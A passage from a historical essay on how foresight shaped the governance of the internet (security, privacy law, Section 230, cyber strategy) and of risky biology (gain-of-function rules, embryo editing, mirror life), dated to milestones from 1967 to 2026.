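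- **First large harm or crisis:** none known from accidents with recombinant DNA. The Sverdlovsk leak of 1979 involved a natural strain of anthrax.

For embryo research:

- **First serious analysis:** May 1979, when the Ethics Advisory Board reported.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which took over from the voluntary authority in 1991.
- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** the 1990 Act, 11 years after the board's report and 26 years before anyone could grow an embryo for nearly 14 days. Parliament can amend the Act, but when it did so in 2008 it kept the limit.
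- **First large harm or crisis:** none of the kind the limit was meant to prevent.

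## The internet: security, law and cyber strategy, 1967 to 2026

The engineers who built the internet received an accurate warning about its security before they had connected two computers. They went ahead without the safeguards, partly for good reasons, and the repairs have taken decades. *Social Control of Technological Risks* implies that the internet should be among the hardest technologies to govern. Intruders could steal information and disrupt services. People's privacy and reputations were also at risk, and later so were systems that hostile states might sabotage.

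### Ware's warnings

By the mid-1960s many people could share one computer through terminals and telephone lines. The machine held all their programs and files, so one user might be able to read another's. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, the RAND engineer Willis Ware (1967) went through such a system part by part and listed what could go wrong. Eavesdroppers could pick up radiation from the circuits. A maintenance engineer could rewire the machine so that its protections only appeared to work. An intruder could easily learn a password that people used more than once. Ware expected attempts to break into commercial computers as well as military ones. He thought networks would "inevitably go international", and asked whether a foreign government might attack a private company's network.

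Ware also considered who would pay for protection. An outsider trying to get information and an owner trying to protect it will each spend up to what it is worth to them. Suppose a company's file on its customers is worth $50,000 to the company, but a leak would cost the customers $10 million. The company has no reason of its own to spend more than $50,000 protecting the file. He noted that information could also matter to other people and to society, but they do not decide how much the company spends.

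In October 1967 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, set up a task force on the problem, chaired by Ware. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a security clearance and every terminal and line was physically secure. Nobody could yet protect an "open environment", with uncleared users at unprotected terminals. The task force wanted designers to install security controls "before the fact", and suggested that ARPA pay for some of the research.

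At the time, ARPA was building an open system called the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. It had connected its first two computers in October 1969, less than four months before the report. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the ARPANET programme, sat on the task force's steering group, so the analysis reached the person in charge of the network early.

Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016) suggests why Ware's 1967 paper changed so little. When a senior ARPA official asked Roberts's team about the paper, they pleaded with him not to require security. They said it would be like expecting the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. They wanted to get the network working and take the rest step by step. Deferring security was sensible for an experiment that connected a few universities.

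The Defense Department classified the 1970 Defense Science Board report because readers might take it for official policy, which kept it from most of the other people who might have used it. According to the report's opening page, everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library. RAND published an open edition in October 1979, after engineers had worked out most of the internet's basic design. In 2001 *Ware to Start?* recommended that university courses on computer security begin with the report, because the problems it identified were still the right ones.

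The task force also advised against putting classified information on open systems. The armed forces broadly followed that advice by keeping their secrets on separate networks, but nobody had a similar duty to protect everyone else.

### What the designers wanted

David Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, recorded the aims that had come first. Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had helped to lead the design of TCP/IP, the rules by which separate networks exchange data in small packets. The main goal was to connect networks that already existed. Below it came seven others, in order of importance:

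1. keep communicating when networks or routers fail;
2. support several types of service;
3. accommodate many kinds of network;
4. let different organisations manage their own parts;
5. be cost-effective;
6. make it easy to attach a computer;
7. account for the resources people use.

Clark wrote that ordering the goals differently would have produced an entirely different network. In a 2013 commentary, he noted that the list did not contain the word "security". Even the first goal concerned equipment failures, with no mention that someone might cause them deliberately. He found it hard to reconstruct what he and his colleagues had been thinking. Around 2008, he had put security first in a list of requirements for a future internet.

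The goals explain much of how the internet works. Routers keep no record of the conversations passing through them, so if one fails, the packets can take another path and the conversation continues. The computers at each end do the complicated work, and the network relies on them to behave properly. Routers therefore deliver an intruder's packets along with everyone else's.

The designers also had fewer choices than the list suggests. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers verify each other's messages without first sharing a secret, appeared in print only in 1976, and the National Security Agency (NSA) kept much of what it knew about encryption to itself. Slow hardware ruled out other precautions. Engineers rejected a mid-1970s proposal for variable-length addresses, which would have let the network grow indefinitely, because routers of the day would have struggled to read them fast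 enough. They settled on a fixed length that allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the central supply ran out in 2011. Networks are still moving to the longer addresses that engineers specified in the 1990s.

### The Morris worm

Clark's paper appeared in August 1988. On 2 November Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It got in through flaws in two common programs, one for mail and one for looking up users, and by guessing passwords. It also used lists of trusted machines, which let a user of one computer log in to another without a password. Morris had programmed it to check whether a computer already had a copy, but to install another copy anyway one time in seven, in case an administrator had faked the result. This rate was so high that the copies overwhelmed the machines.

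*Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), says the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, when the whole internet had just over 60,000. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but a few changes to the program could have made it destructive. In July 1989, GAO complained in its testimony, *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989), that nobody was responsible for security across the network.

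Within weeks, the worm led ARPA, by then called DARPA, to fund a permanent emergency response centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT could coordinate repairs to particular flaws but could not change how the network worked.

### Repairing one protocol

Routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to choose paths between the internet's networks. Boston University's *Border Gateway Protocol and insecurity* recounts that Yakov Rekhter and Kirk Lougheed sketched it on three napkins in January 1989 as a quick fix. They did not anticipate malicious use, although the Morris worm had struck two months earlier. Each network announces which blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. The protocol gives routers no way to check whether the announcement is true.

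*Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?*, by Sharon Goldberg, gives an example of the consequences. In February 2008 the Pakistani authorities demanded that YouTube be blocked in Pakistan, so Pakistan Telecom announced some of YouTube's addresses as its own. YouTube had announced a block of 1,024 addresses, and Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them. Routers always use the route for the smallest announced block that contains an address, so they sent traffic for those 256 addresses to Pakistan Telecom wherever its announcement reached. The announcement leaked to PCCW, a large international carrier, which passed it on. Within minutes, the false route had captured YouTube traffic from at least two thirds of the internet.

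PCCW could have prevented the YouTube outage by checking its customer's announcements against a list. But PCCW would have paid for the list, while YouTube and its viewers suffered the outage. Ware had described much the same gap between those who pay for protection and those who need it.

In the main repair, the holder of an address block publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks use these records to detect and discard false announcements. In 2014 such records existed for about 4% of the routes that networks announced. By December 2025, according to *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025), they existed for almost 60% of address blocks.

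Checking has spread more slowly. *SoK* (Mirdita, Schulmann and Waidner, 2025) reported that 27% of networks did it. This is because network operators see little risk in signing a record but fear that checking will make them discard legitimate traffic, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) from APNIC, which hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. If 60% of blocks have records and 27% of networks check, a randomly chosen network can itself reject a false claim to a randomly chosen block only about 16% of the time (0.60 × 0.27). Actual protection is higher because many large carriers check and shield the networks behind them.

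Signed records also don't stop an attacker from inventing a path that ends at the right network. A newer kind of record addresses this, but only about 0.5% of networks had published one by February 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

In 1989 two engineers could have changed the protocol by themselves. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) counts about 74,000 networks that now use it. They must all stay compatible during any change, and no authority can order them to make one. According to the roadmap, experts have raised concerns about the protocol's basic weaknesses for more than 25 years.

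### Records and privacy

Ware also worked on what organisations might do with information they held legitimately. In 1970 he wrote that an operator running a data bank for profit might neither know nor care how its clients used the data. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, Ware (1970) wanted safeguards in place before data banks could "proliferate widely and without control".

Two years later the US health department set up a committee on the subject, which Ware came to chair. Its July 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code with five principles. No organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it, correct it, and prevent its use for a new purpose without their consent. Organisations should make sure their data are reliable and take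 precautions against misuse.

These principles became the basis of privacy law in much of the world, including the European Union. In the United States, Congress used them in the Privacy Act of December 1974, only 17 months after the report. The analysis was already available when the Watergate scandal created demand for it by showing legislators what officials might do with private information.

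The committee had wanted the code to apply to every computerised system of personal data, but the Act covered only federal agencies. Ware himself had come to support a narrower law, and *Computer Privacy and Computer Security* (Ware, 1974) proposed a general law for the public sector and specific laws for private companies "as difficulties are discovered". Congress has roughly followed that course, passing separate laws for video rentals, medical records and children's data. But difficulties with private companies became clear only after a large advertising industry had grown up around personal data, with an interest in weak rules. At the start of 2026 the United States still had no general privacy law for companies.

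### The opening of the internet and the end of the OTA

Until the 1990s the National Science Foundation ran the internet's main American backbone and restricted it to research and education. It shut the backbone down on 30 April 1995 and left the traffic to commercial carriers. After that, anyone could do business across the whole network.

Five months later, in September 1995, the new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Congress's main source of technical analysis, to save its cost of about $22 million a year. Congress had created OTA in 1972 to study the consequences of new technologies. In September 1994 the office had published *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, which discussed, among other options, whether Congress should establish a federal privacy commission.

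Congress's closure of the office is the clearest case in the four histories of analytic capacity shrinking while the stakes grew. It is harder to show that the closure changed any decision about the internet, because Congress had already had the 1994 report for a year by then and had not created the commission.

### Section 230

In 1995 Congress was also deciding who should be liable for what people wrote online. Two court rulings had made it safest for companies to moderate nothing. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, was like a bookshop and not liable for a defamatory item it didn't know about. The brokerage Stratton Oakmont later sued Prodigy, which did screen its users' posts, because an anonymous user had accused the firm of fraud. In May 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy was a publisher and could be liable for everything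 its users posted.

Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote an amendment to fix this, which the House passed by 420 votes to 4 that August. It became Section 230 of the Communications Act when President Bill Clinton signed a larger bill on 8 February 1996. It has two main parts:

- A court may not treat an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts.
- A service does not become liable by removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable.

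Section 230 does not protect a service from federal criminal law or claims over intellectual property.

Cox and Wyden could not have known about social media feeds. In 1996, fewer than one person in a hundred worldwide used the internet, and no company was choosing posts for billions of people by predicting what would hold their attention. They solved the problem they could see, and their solution made it possible to run sites that consist mostly of other people's writing, such as Wikipedia.

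They could, however, have known about a middle course, because a bookseller who learns that a book is defamatory and goes on selling it may be liable. The new law did not state clearly whether the same rule applied to online services, and a case soon tested it. In April 1995 an anonymous user of America Online posted advertisements for T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing. They gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements. Zeran received abusive calls every few minutes and asked the company to act. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the company even after he had complained.

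Congress adopted a system of complaints and removals for copyright in 1998, and the European Union made hosts liable for illegal material they knew about in 2000. Such rules have a drawback, because a company can avoid trouble by deleting anything that someone complains about, so it is hard to call the American choice a mistake on the evidence of 1996. But Congress could have required a review after ten years without forecasting anything.

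The strongest evidence of large-scale harm came two decades later. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country, after people had used Facebook for years to spread hatred of them. The chairman of a UN investigation said in 2018 that social media had played a determining role. That same year Congress made its only major exception to Section 230, for sex trafficking.

Section 230 was still in force in 2026, but courts had begun to distinguish what users post from how companies design their products. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. The case focused on the design of the apps because Section 230 kept the jury from blaming the companies for other people's posts. Members of both parties have proposed repealing Section 230.

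### What forecasters expected

Elon University's Imagining the Internet archive holds more than 4,000 predictions from 1990 to 1995, so we can compare what legislators might have read with what happened. Some of the best-known date from 1995:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Negroponte, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | People would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet | Hit; Amazon opened that July |
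| Negroponte | Everyone would read a personalised newspaper | Hit in outline, though companies, more than readers, do the selecting |
| Bill Gates, Microsoft | People would carry a pocket computer for messages, maps and payments | Hit |
| Clifford Stoll, astronomer | No online database would replace the daily newspaper | Miss, though he was right that much online information would be unreliable |
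| Robert Metcalfe, network engineer | The internet would collapse in 1996 | Miss; he later ate his column in public |

The writer John Perry Barlow made another failed prediction on the day Clinton signed Section 230. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, he told governments that they had no sovereignty online. China was already building the controls that proved him wrong.

Forecasters were better at predicting what people would do with the internet than who would profit from it and how that would affect everyone else. One exception was a 1996 warning by the economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson that people able to choose their contacts online might split into groups that rarely heard from each other. Researchers still argue about how far this has happened. But among 4,000 predictions some were bound to come true, and a member of Congress had no way of telling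 which. Technical credentials were not a reliable guide. Metcalfe, who was wrong, had helped to invent Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, and had better credentials than most of the people who were right.

### From cyberwar to Stuxnet

Military strategists came to the subject later than engineers or lawyers. In 1993 John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND published *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, which distinguished "cyberwar" from "netwar". In cyberwar, armed forces would try to disrupt the enemy's information and communications. In netwar, states or loosely organised groups would try to change what a population believed about itself and the world. Arquilla and Ronfeldt expected networks of small groups to outmanoeuvre hierarchies. The article anticipated both al-Qaeda and online disinformation campaigns, but gave little idea of how to defend against either.

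Officials paid more attention to a demonstration. In June 1997 a team from the NSA played the enemy in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. The team broke into the Pacific Command's computers within days, using publicly available tools, and also showed how an attacker might disrupt electricity and emergency telephone services. The following year the Pentagon set up its first joint task force to defend its networks.

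Attacks by states, or on their behalf, soon became public. In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, and for about three weeks floods of traffic disrupted the websites of its government, banks and newspapers. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It had probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings.

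### Nye's clock and Healey's alarms

In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, published the year after Stuxnet came to light, Nye (2011) compared strategic thinking about computer networks with the early study of nuclear weapons. He judged the thinking about networks "chronologically equivalent to 1960 but conceptually more equivalent to 1950". The web had been in wide use for about 15 years, as long as nuclear weapons had existed by 1960. But analysts still had no settled view of deterrence, escalation or arms control for computer networks, or of how these fitted into a national strategy.

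Nye gave several reasons. The technology kept changing, and he compared the web to the hydrogen bomb because both made existing strategies obsolete. Private companies owned most of the network, underinvested in security and concealed break-ins to protect their share prices. Nobody had seen a full cyber war between states, though cyber strategists, unlike nuclear strategists, could learn from constant smaller attacks. An automatic defence might have 300 milliseconds to respond, compared with 30 minutes for a missile attack, so officials would have to set the rules in advance.

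The comparison depends on the starting date. Nye counted from the spread of the web because the internet had been a research tool before that. If we count from the ARPANET's first connection in 1969, strategists had already had 42 years, and the lag looks much worse.

Jason Healey, a former White House official, blamed forgetfulness. The Atlantic Council's *The Lessons of Cyber Conflict History, So Far…* (2013), an excerpt from a history he edited, counts at least seven "wake-up calls", each of which shocked officials who then forgot it:

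1. the Morris worm;
2. Eligible Receiver and a set of real intrusions in 1998;
3. Moonlight Maze, a long espionage campaign against American networks;
4. Chinese espionage;
5. the attacks on Estonia and, in 2008, Georgia;
6. Buckshot Yankee, the Pentagon's response to an infection of its classified networks in 2008;
7. Stuxnet.

Healey's best evidence is a set of paired quotations. In 1979 an Air Force officer wrote that few if any security controls had stopped a team of testers from getting whatever information they wanted. In 2008 an NSA tester said that his teams "do get into most of the networks we target". The Army was teaching its new specialists that the main threat before 2007 had been "noise".

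Defenders may instead have remembered the problem but been unable to solve it, because attackers improved too and the incentives stayed the same. The quotations fit this explanation almost as well. The Atlantic Council excerpt lists organisations created after several of the alarms, so governments did respond, but they set up new offices more readily than they changed who paid for insecure software.

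### What has happened since

Healey also found that people had exaggerated the danger of sudden catastrophe and underestimated espionage. States had not launched large, damaging attacks without warning, and no attack had been both widespread and lasting. These findings have held up fairly well. Russia disabled a satellite network as it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but bombs and artillery did far more damage than hacking.

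Two of Healey's findings are out of date. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The American government put the damage at about $10 billion. The program relied partly on a tool leaked from the NSA. Healey also wrote in 2013 that nobody was known to have died from a cyber attack, but in 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that one had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a blood test.

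Diplomats have made some progress too. Nye expected states to cooperate first against criminals, and the UN adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024. In 2015 UN members endorsed voluntary norms, including one against damaging each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. But in 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for a future conflict.

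In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One had been in the TCP code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Ware had explained in 1967 that such flaws survive because large programs have so many internal paths that some errors may appear only once. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁶⁰ paths, and a computer testing a million every second would need more than 36,000 years to test them all. AI models can read the code and reason about where it might fail, so finding flaws takes much less work. People still have to test the repairs and install them on millions of machines, so defenders gain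 only if they can do this faster than attackers can use the same discoveries.

### Would more foresight have done harm?

Many engineers would object that the open design produced the benefits. Tim Berners-Lee didn't need anyone's permission to build the web on the internet. In the 1980s governments favoured a rival set of protocols that committees had planned more thoroughly, but TCP/IP won because it already worked. France's Minitel, a centrally run network, reached millions of homes a decade before the web, but it offered far less room for invention and closed in 2012. Multics, an operating system whose designers took security seriously from the 1960s, ran at only about 80 sites.

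Foresight has also sometimes made the internet less safe. American officials realised early that strong encryption would hamper their spies, so they restricted its export. Software companies added weak versions for foreign customers. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but the weak versions remained in many products. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick web browsers and servers into using them.

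These examples are good evidence against letting a cautious authority decide in the 1970s what people might do online. They are weaker evidence against Ware's recommendations, which would have restricted very little. Neither a routing protocol with room for signatures nor a date for reviewing Section 230 would have stopped anyone from building the web. Such measures would have kept options open, as David Collingridge advised. Engineers in a hurry might still have refused them, since each would have taken some time and effort at the start and helped mainly people who were not yet using the network.

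### The four dates

For security:

- **First serious analysis:** April 1967, when Ware presented his paper.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** the Defense Department's Computer Security Center, in 1981. CERT, the first group for the internet as a whole, followed in 1988.
- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** the ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, nearly 16 years after Ware's paper. The network had replaced its earlier protocol in that switch, so the choices of 1969 were still reversible.
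- **First large harm or crisis:** the Morris worm of November 1988, 21 years after the paper.

For law and social effects:

- **First serious analysis:** the July 1973 report on records and privacy. Lawyers began to study liability for online posts in the 1980s.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** the OTA, which began work in 1974. Congress closed it in 1995.
- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** the commercial opening of April 1995, without a general privacy law, almost 22 years after the report. Section 230 followed in February 1996.
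- **First large harm or crisis:** the violence in Myanmar in 2017, 21 years after Section 230, though social media was only one cause.

For cyber strategy:

- **First serious analysis:** 1993, when Arquilla and Ronfeldt published their article. Ware had raised the possibility of attacks by foreign governments in 1967 but did not develop it.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** the Air Force Information Warfare Center, also in 1993.
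- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** the use of Stuxnet, by 2009, about 16 years after the article. Its makers could not take back the code or the precedent.
- **First large harm or crisis:** NotPetya in June 2017, 24 years after the article. Estonia had recovered from the attacks of 2007 within weeks.

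## Dangerous pathogens, gene editing and mirror life, 2001 to 2026

By 2001 people who studied the dangers of biology were no longer scarce. The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had existed for more than 25 years, and governments, universities and national academies employed specialists in biosecurity and bioethics. They first had to deal with experiments that might help someone start a pandemic, then with changes to human embryos that later generations would inherit. In 2024 a group of scientists described a hypothetical bacterium that might kill people, animals and plants around the world.

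### The Fink report

Early in 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse plagues reported that they had unexpectedly made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, though it does not make people ill. That autumn, somebody posted anthrax to American senators and journalists, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. According to *Dual-use decision making*, these events made policymakers aware of the "dual-use dilemma", in which the same research can help people or help someone attack them.

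A National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in draft in October 2003 and in final form in 2004. The committee explained that existing rules protected laboratory workers and their neighbours from accidents but did not address deliberate misuse. No national or international body was responsible for deciding, before an experiment took place, whether the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits.

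The committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that needed such a review. Two of them were making a pathogen spread more easily and changing which species it could infect. Local biosafety committees, about 400 of which already existed because of the recombinant DNA rules, would review each proposal and send doubtful ones to the NIH's advisory committee. Journals would police themselves. A new advisory board of scientists and security experts would update the list and advise on hard cases.

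The government created the board, which first met in 2005 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but did not adopt the system of reviews that the board was supposed to advise. Officials could ask the board for an opinion, but scientists did not have to show it their proposals. In 2005 officials asked about papers describing a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, after the researchers had finished and when the journals were about to publish, and the board approved. In 2007 the board proposed its own system for identifying risky research in advance, and the government took almost five years to issue a policy.

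### Bird flu

H5N1, a bird flu virus, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. The NIH had helped pay for both projects. Their aims fell within the Fink committee's classes of experiment, but no national body had considered the risk of misuse before the work began.

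In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions of the two finished manuscripts without the details someone would need to repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed the following month to stop such experiments for 60 days. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they ended up waiting until January 2013. Officials, however, had no workable way to give the withheld details only to the scientists who needed them. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so.

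The Fink committee had described this kind of experiment eight years earlier, so lack of foresight cannot explain why the review came so late. The local committees that the Fink committee wanted to use already existed, but their job was to check containment, and nobody had told them to check for misuse. The NIH, which would have run the national review, also wanted the results. Its director and two colleagues argued in a newspaper in December 2011 that the flu research was worth the risk because it could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Few biologists had taken much interest in the dual-use problem. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) says that people largely ignored it until the H5N1 manuscripts appeared.

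An earlier review might well have approved the experiments, as the board eventually approved the papers. But reviewers could have asked for a safer design or decided in advance what the scientists would publish. By 2011 the results existed, several people had read them, and two research teams had years of work at stake.

The government issued its first policy on such research on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting to reconsider the manuscripts. The policy required federal agencies to look for seven types of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins. Matching rules for universities and other institutions, described in The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, came out in September 2014 and took effect the next year.

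### From a pause to a prohibition

The debate then shifted from misuse to accidents. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October, the White House paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous.

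Experts' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than three million. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a laboratory doing this work had between a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that for his own laboratory the figure was closer to once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had based their estimate on past infections in ordinary high-containment laboratories, while Fouchier factored in extra precautions such as vaccinating his staff. Such events would be too rare for either side to test its estimate by waiting.

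The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review proposals before it funded them. The panel met in private and reviewed only a handful of projects. In May 2024 the government announced broader rules. According to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024), they replaced a short list of pathogens with wide categories. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch, a long-standing critic, gave the rules an A minus. The rules applied only to federally funded research.

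Nobody found out whether those rules worked. On 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asked for a new policy within 120 days. NIH's *Implementation Update*, issued two days later, withdrew the agency's instructions for following the 2024 rules. The COVID-19 pandemic had made the subject far more political, because some people believed the virus came from a laboratory while others thought the evidence pointed to animals.

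The new policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The United States Government (2026) now refuses to fund work with a biological agent that would produce any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. A single independent body will review borderline projects, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Six of the seven outcomes closely match classes of experiment in the 2003 Fink report. The Fink committee had already identified the right experiments, and most of the later argument was about who should review them and how strictly.

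Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, said that officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology complained that it would hamper work on outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, 40 projects had been on hold since 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still listed the projects as paused until the NIH set its own requirements.

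The policy still does not cover private laboratories, though an official working group is to consider them. The NIH also wants to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that followed the Asilomar conference. Its draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend biosafety reviews to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

### Edited babies

With gene editing, by contrast, experts spoke before anyone had acted. In 2012 scientists showed that they could use CRISPR, a system that bacteria use against viruses, to cut DNA at a chosen place. The method was cheap, and many laboratories soon learned to use it. Edits to an adult's blood cells are not inherited, but edits to an early embryo can reach every cell in the body, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations.

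A small group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, both organisers of Asilomar, met in California in January 2015 and urged scientists not to attempt heritable editing in patients for the time being. That December the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed with such editing until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate.

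In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because their father carried the virus. But doctors could already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and it was unclear whether every cell carried them. A third edited child was born the following year.

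He Jiankui knew what the experts had said. He attended scientific meetings on the ethics of editing, and he cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies in support of his project. The committee behind the report had concluded that trials of heritable editing might one day be permissible for serious diseases with no reasonable alternative, under strict supervision. His project failed this test, but he could use the report to present his work as something the experts had begun to accept. The summit's conditions were also open to interpretation, because its organisers had not said who would decide when editing was safe enough or when society had reached a consensus, whereas Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research left no such room for argument.

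The summit also had no power to stop anyone. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade what He Jiankui did, but they carried no clear criminal penalty, and investigators later found that he had forged his ethics approval. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none warned the public, and there was no international body for them to tell.

Agreement among nearly all experts offers little protection when many people can act alone. Suppose 1,000 laboratories could edit an embryo, and each has a 99.9% chance of respecting the rule. The chance that all of them respect it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With ten laboratories, it would be 99%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each person independently judges whether a step is worthwhile and acts on that judgement,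 the most optimistic person decides for everybody and is likely to be mistaken.

Governments and scientists responded quickly. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. A group that included one of CRISPR's inventors called for a worldwide moratorium. A World Health Organization committee recommended a confidential way to report rogue experiments. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers dropped most of the qualifications and called heritable editing unacceptable at this time.

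The earlier agreement helped, in that almost nobody defended He and no other scientist had announced an edited baby by the end of 2025. Law probably helped more. In the same month as the 2015 summit, Congress barred American regulators from considering any application for heritable editing, and it has renewed the ban repeatedly. In 2025, however, at least two American start-ups said they were working towards editing embryos, and the Wall Street Journal reported that one had looked into doing so abroad.

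### Mirror life

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* about an organism that nobody could yet make. According to JCVI, an American genomics institute, the article had 38 authors from nine countries and was accompanied by a 300-page technical report. Some of the authors had hoped to create such an organism themselves.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Its molecules would work normally with one another but would fit poorly with those of ordinary organisms. Evolution cannot produce a mirror bacterium because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

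The poor fit worries the authors because immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. They also cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces to the cells that organise a defence. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted this cutting and have not reliably provoked antibodies. Ordinary bacteria slip through the skin, gut and lungs all the time, and the immune system usually clears them. If it failed to detect mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Plants and insects have simpler defences that seem to share this weakness.

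Outside the body, mirror bacteria might have few enemies. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Much of their food would have the wrong handedness, but the authors think the bacteria could find enough nutrients that have no handedness. They fear that mirror bacteria could spread and evolve like an invasive species while repeatedly infecting people, crops and wildlife.

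Adamala and colleagues do not think containment of the kind agreed at Asilomar would be enough, even with weakened bacteria. Laboratories have accidents, and once someone built a weakened mirror bacterium, others could remove its safeguards or copy the method. New antibiotics might protect some patients but could not protect the planet's forests and oceans. Adamala and colleagues also see little need to take the risk, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules for medicine without a living organism. They therefore recommend that nobody create mirror life, that funders refuse to support attempts, and that governments consider controls on a few of the technologies that would lead to it.

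"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" put the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away. Two of the scientists who wrote it gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The Fink committee had thought it unwise to project too far ahead. It considered only experiments that were already possible or soon would be, which would have excluded mirror life.

### How much to forbid

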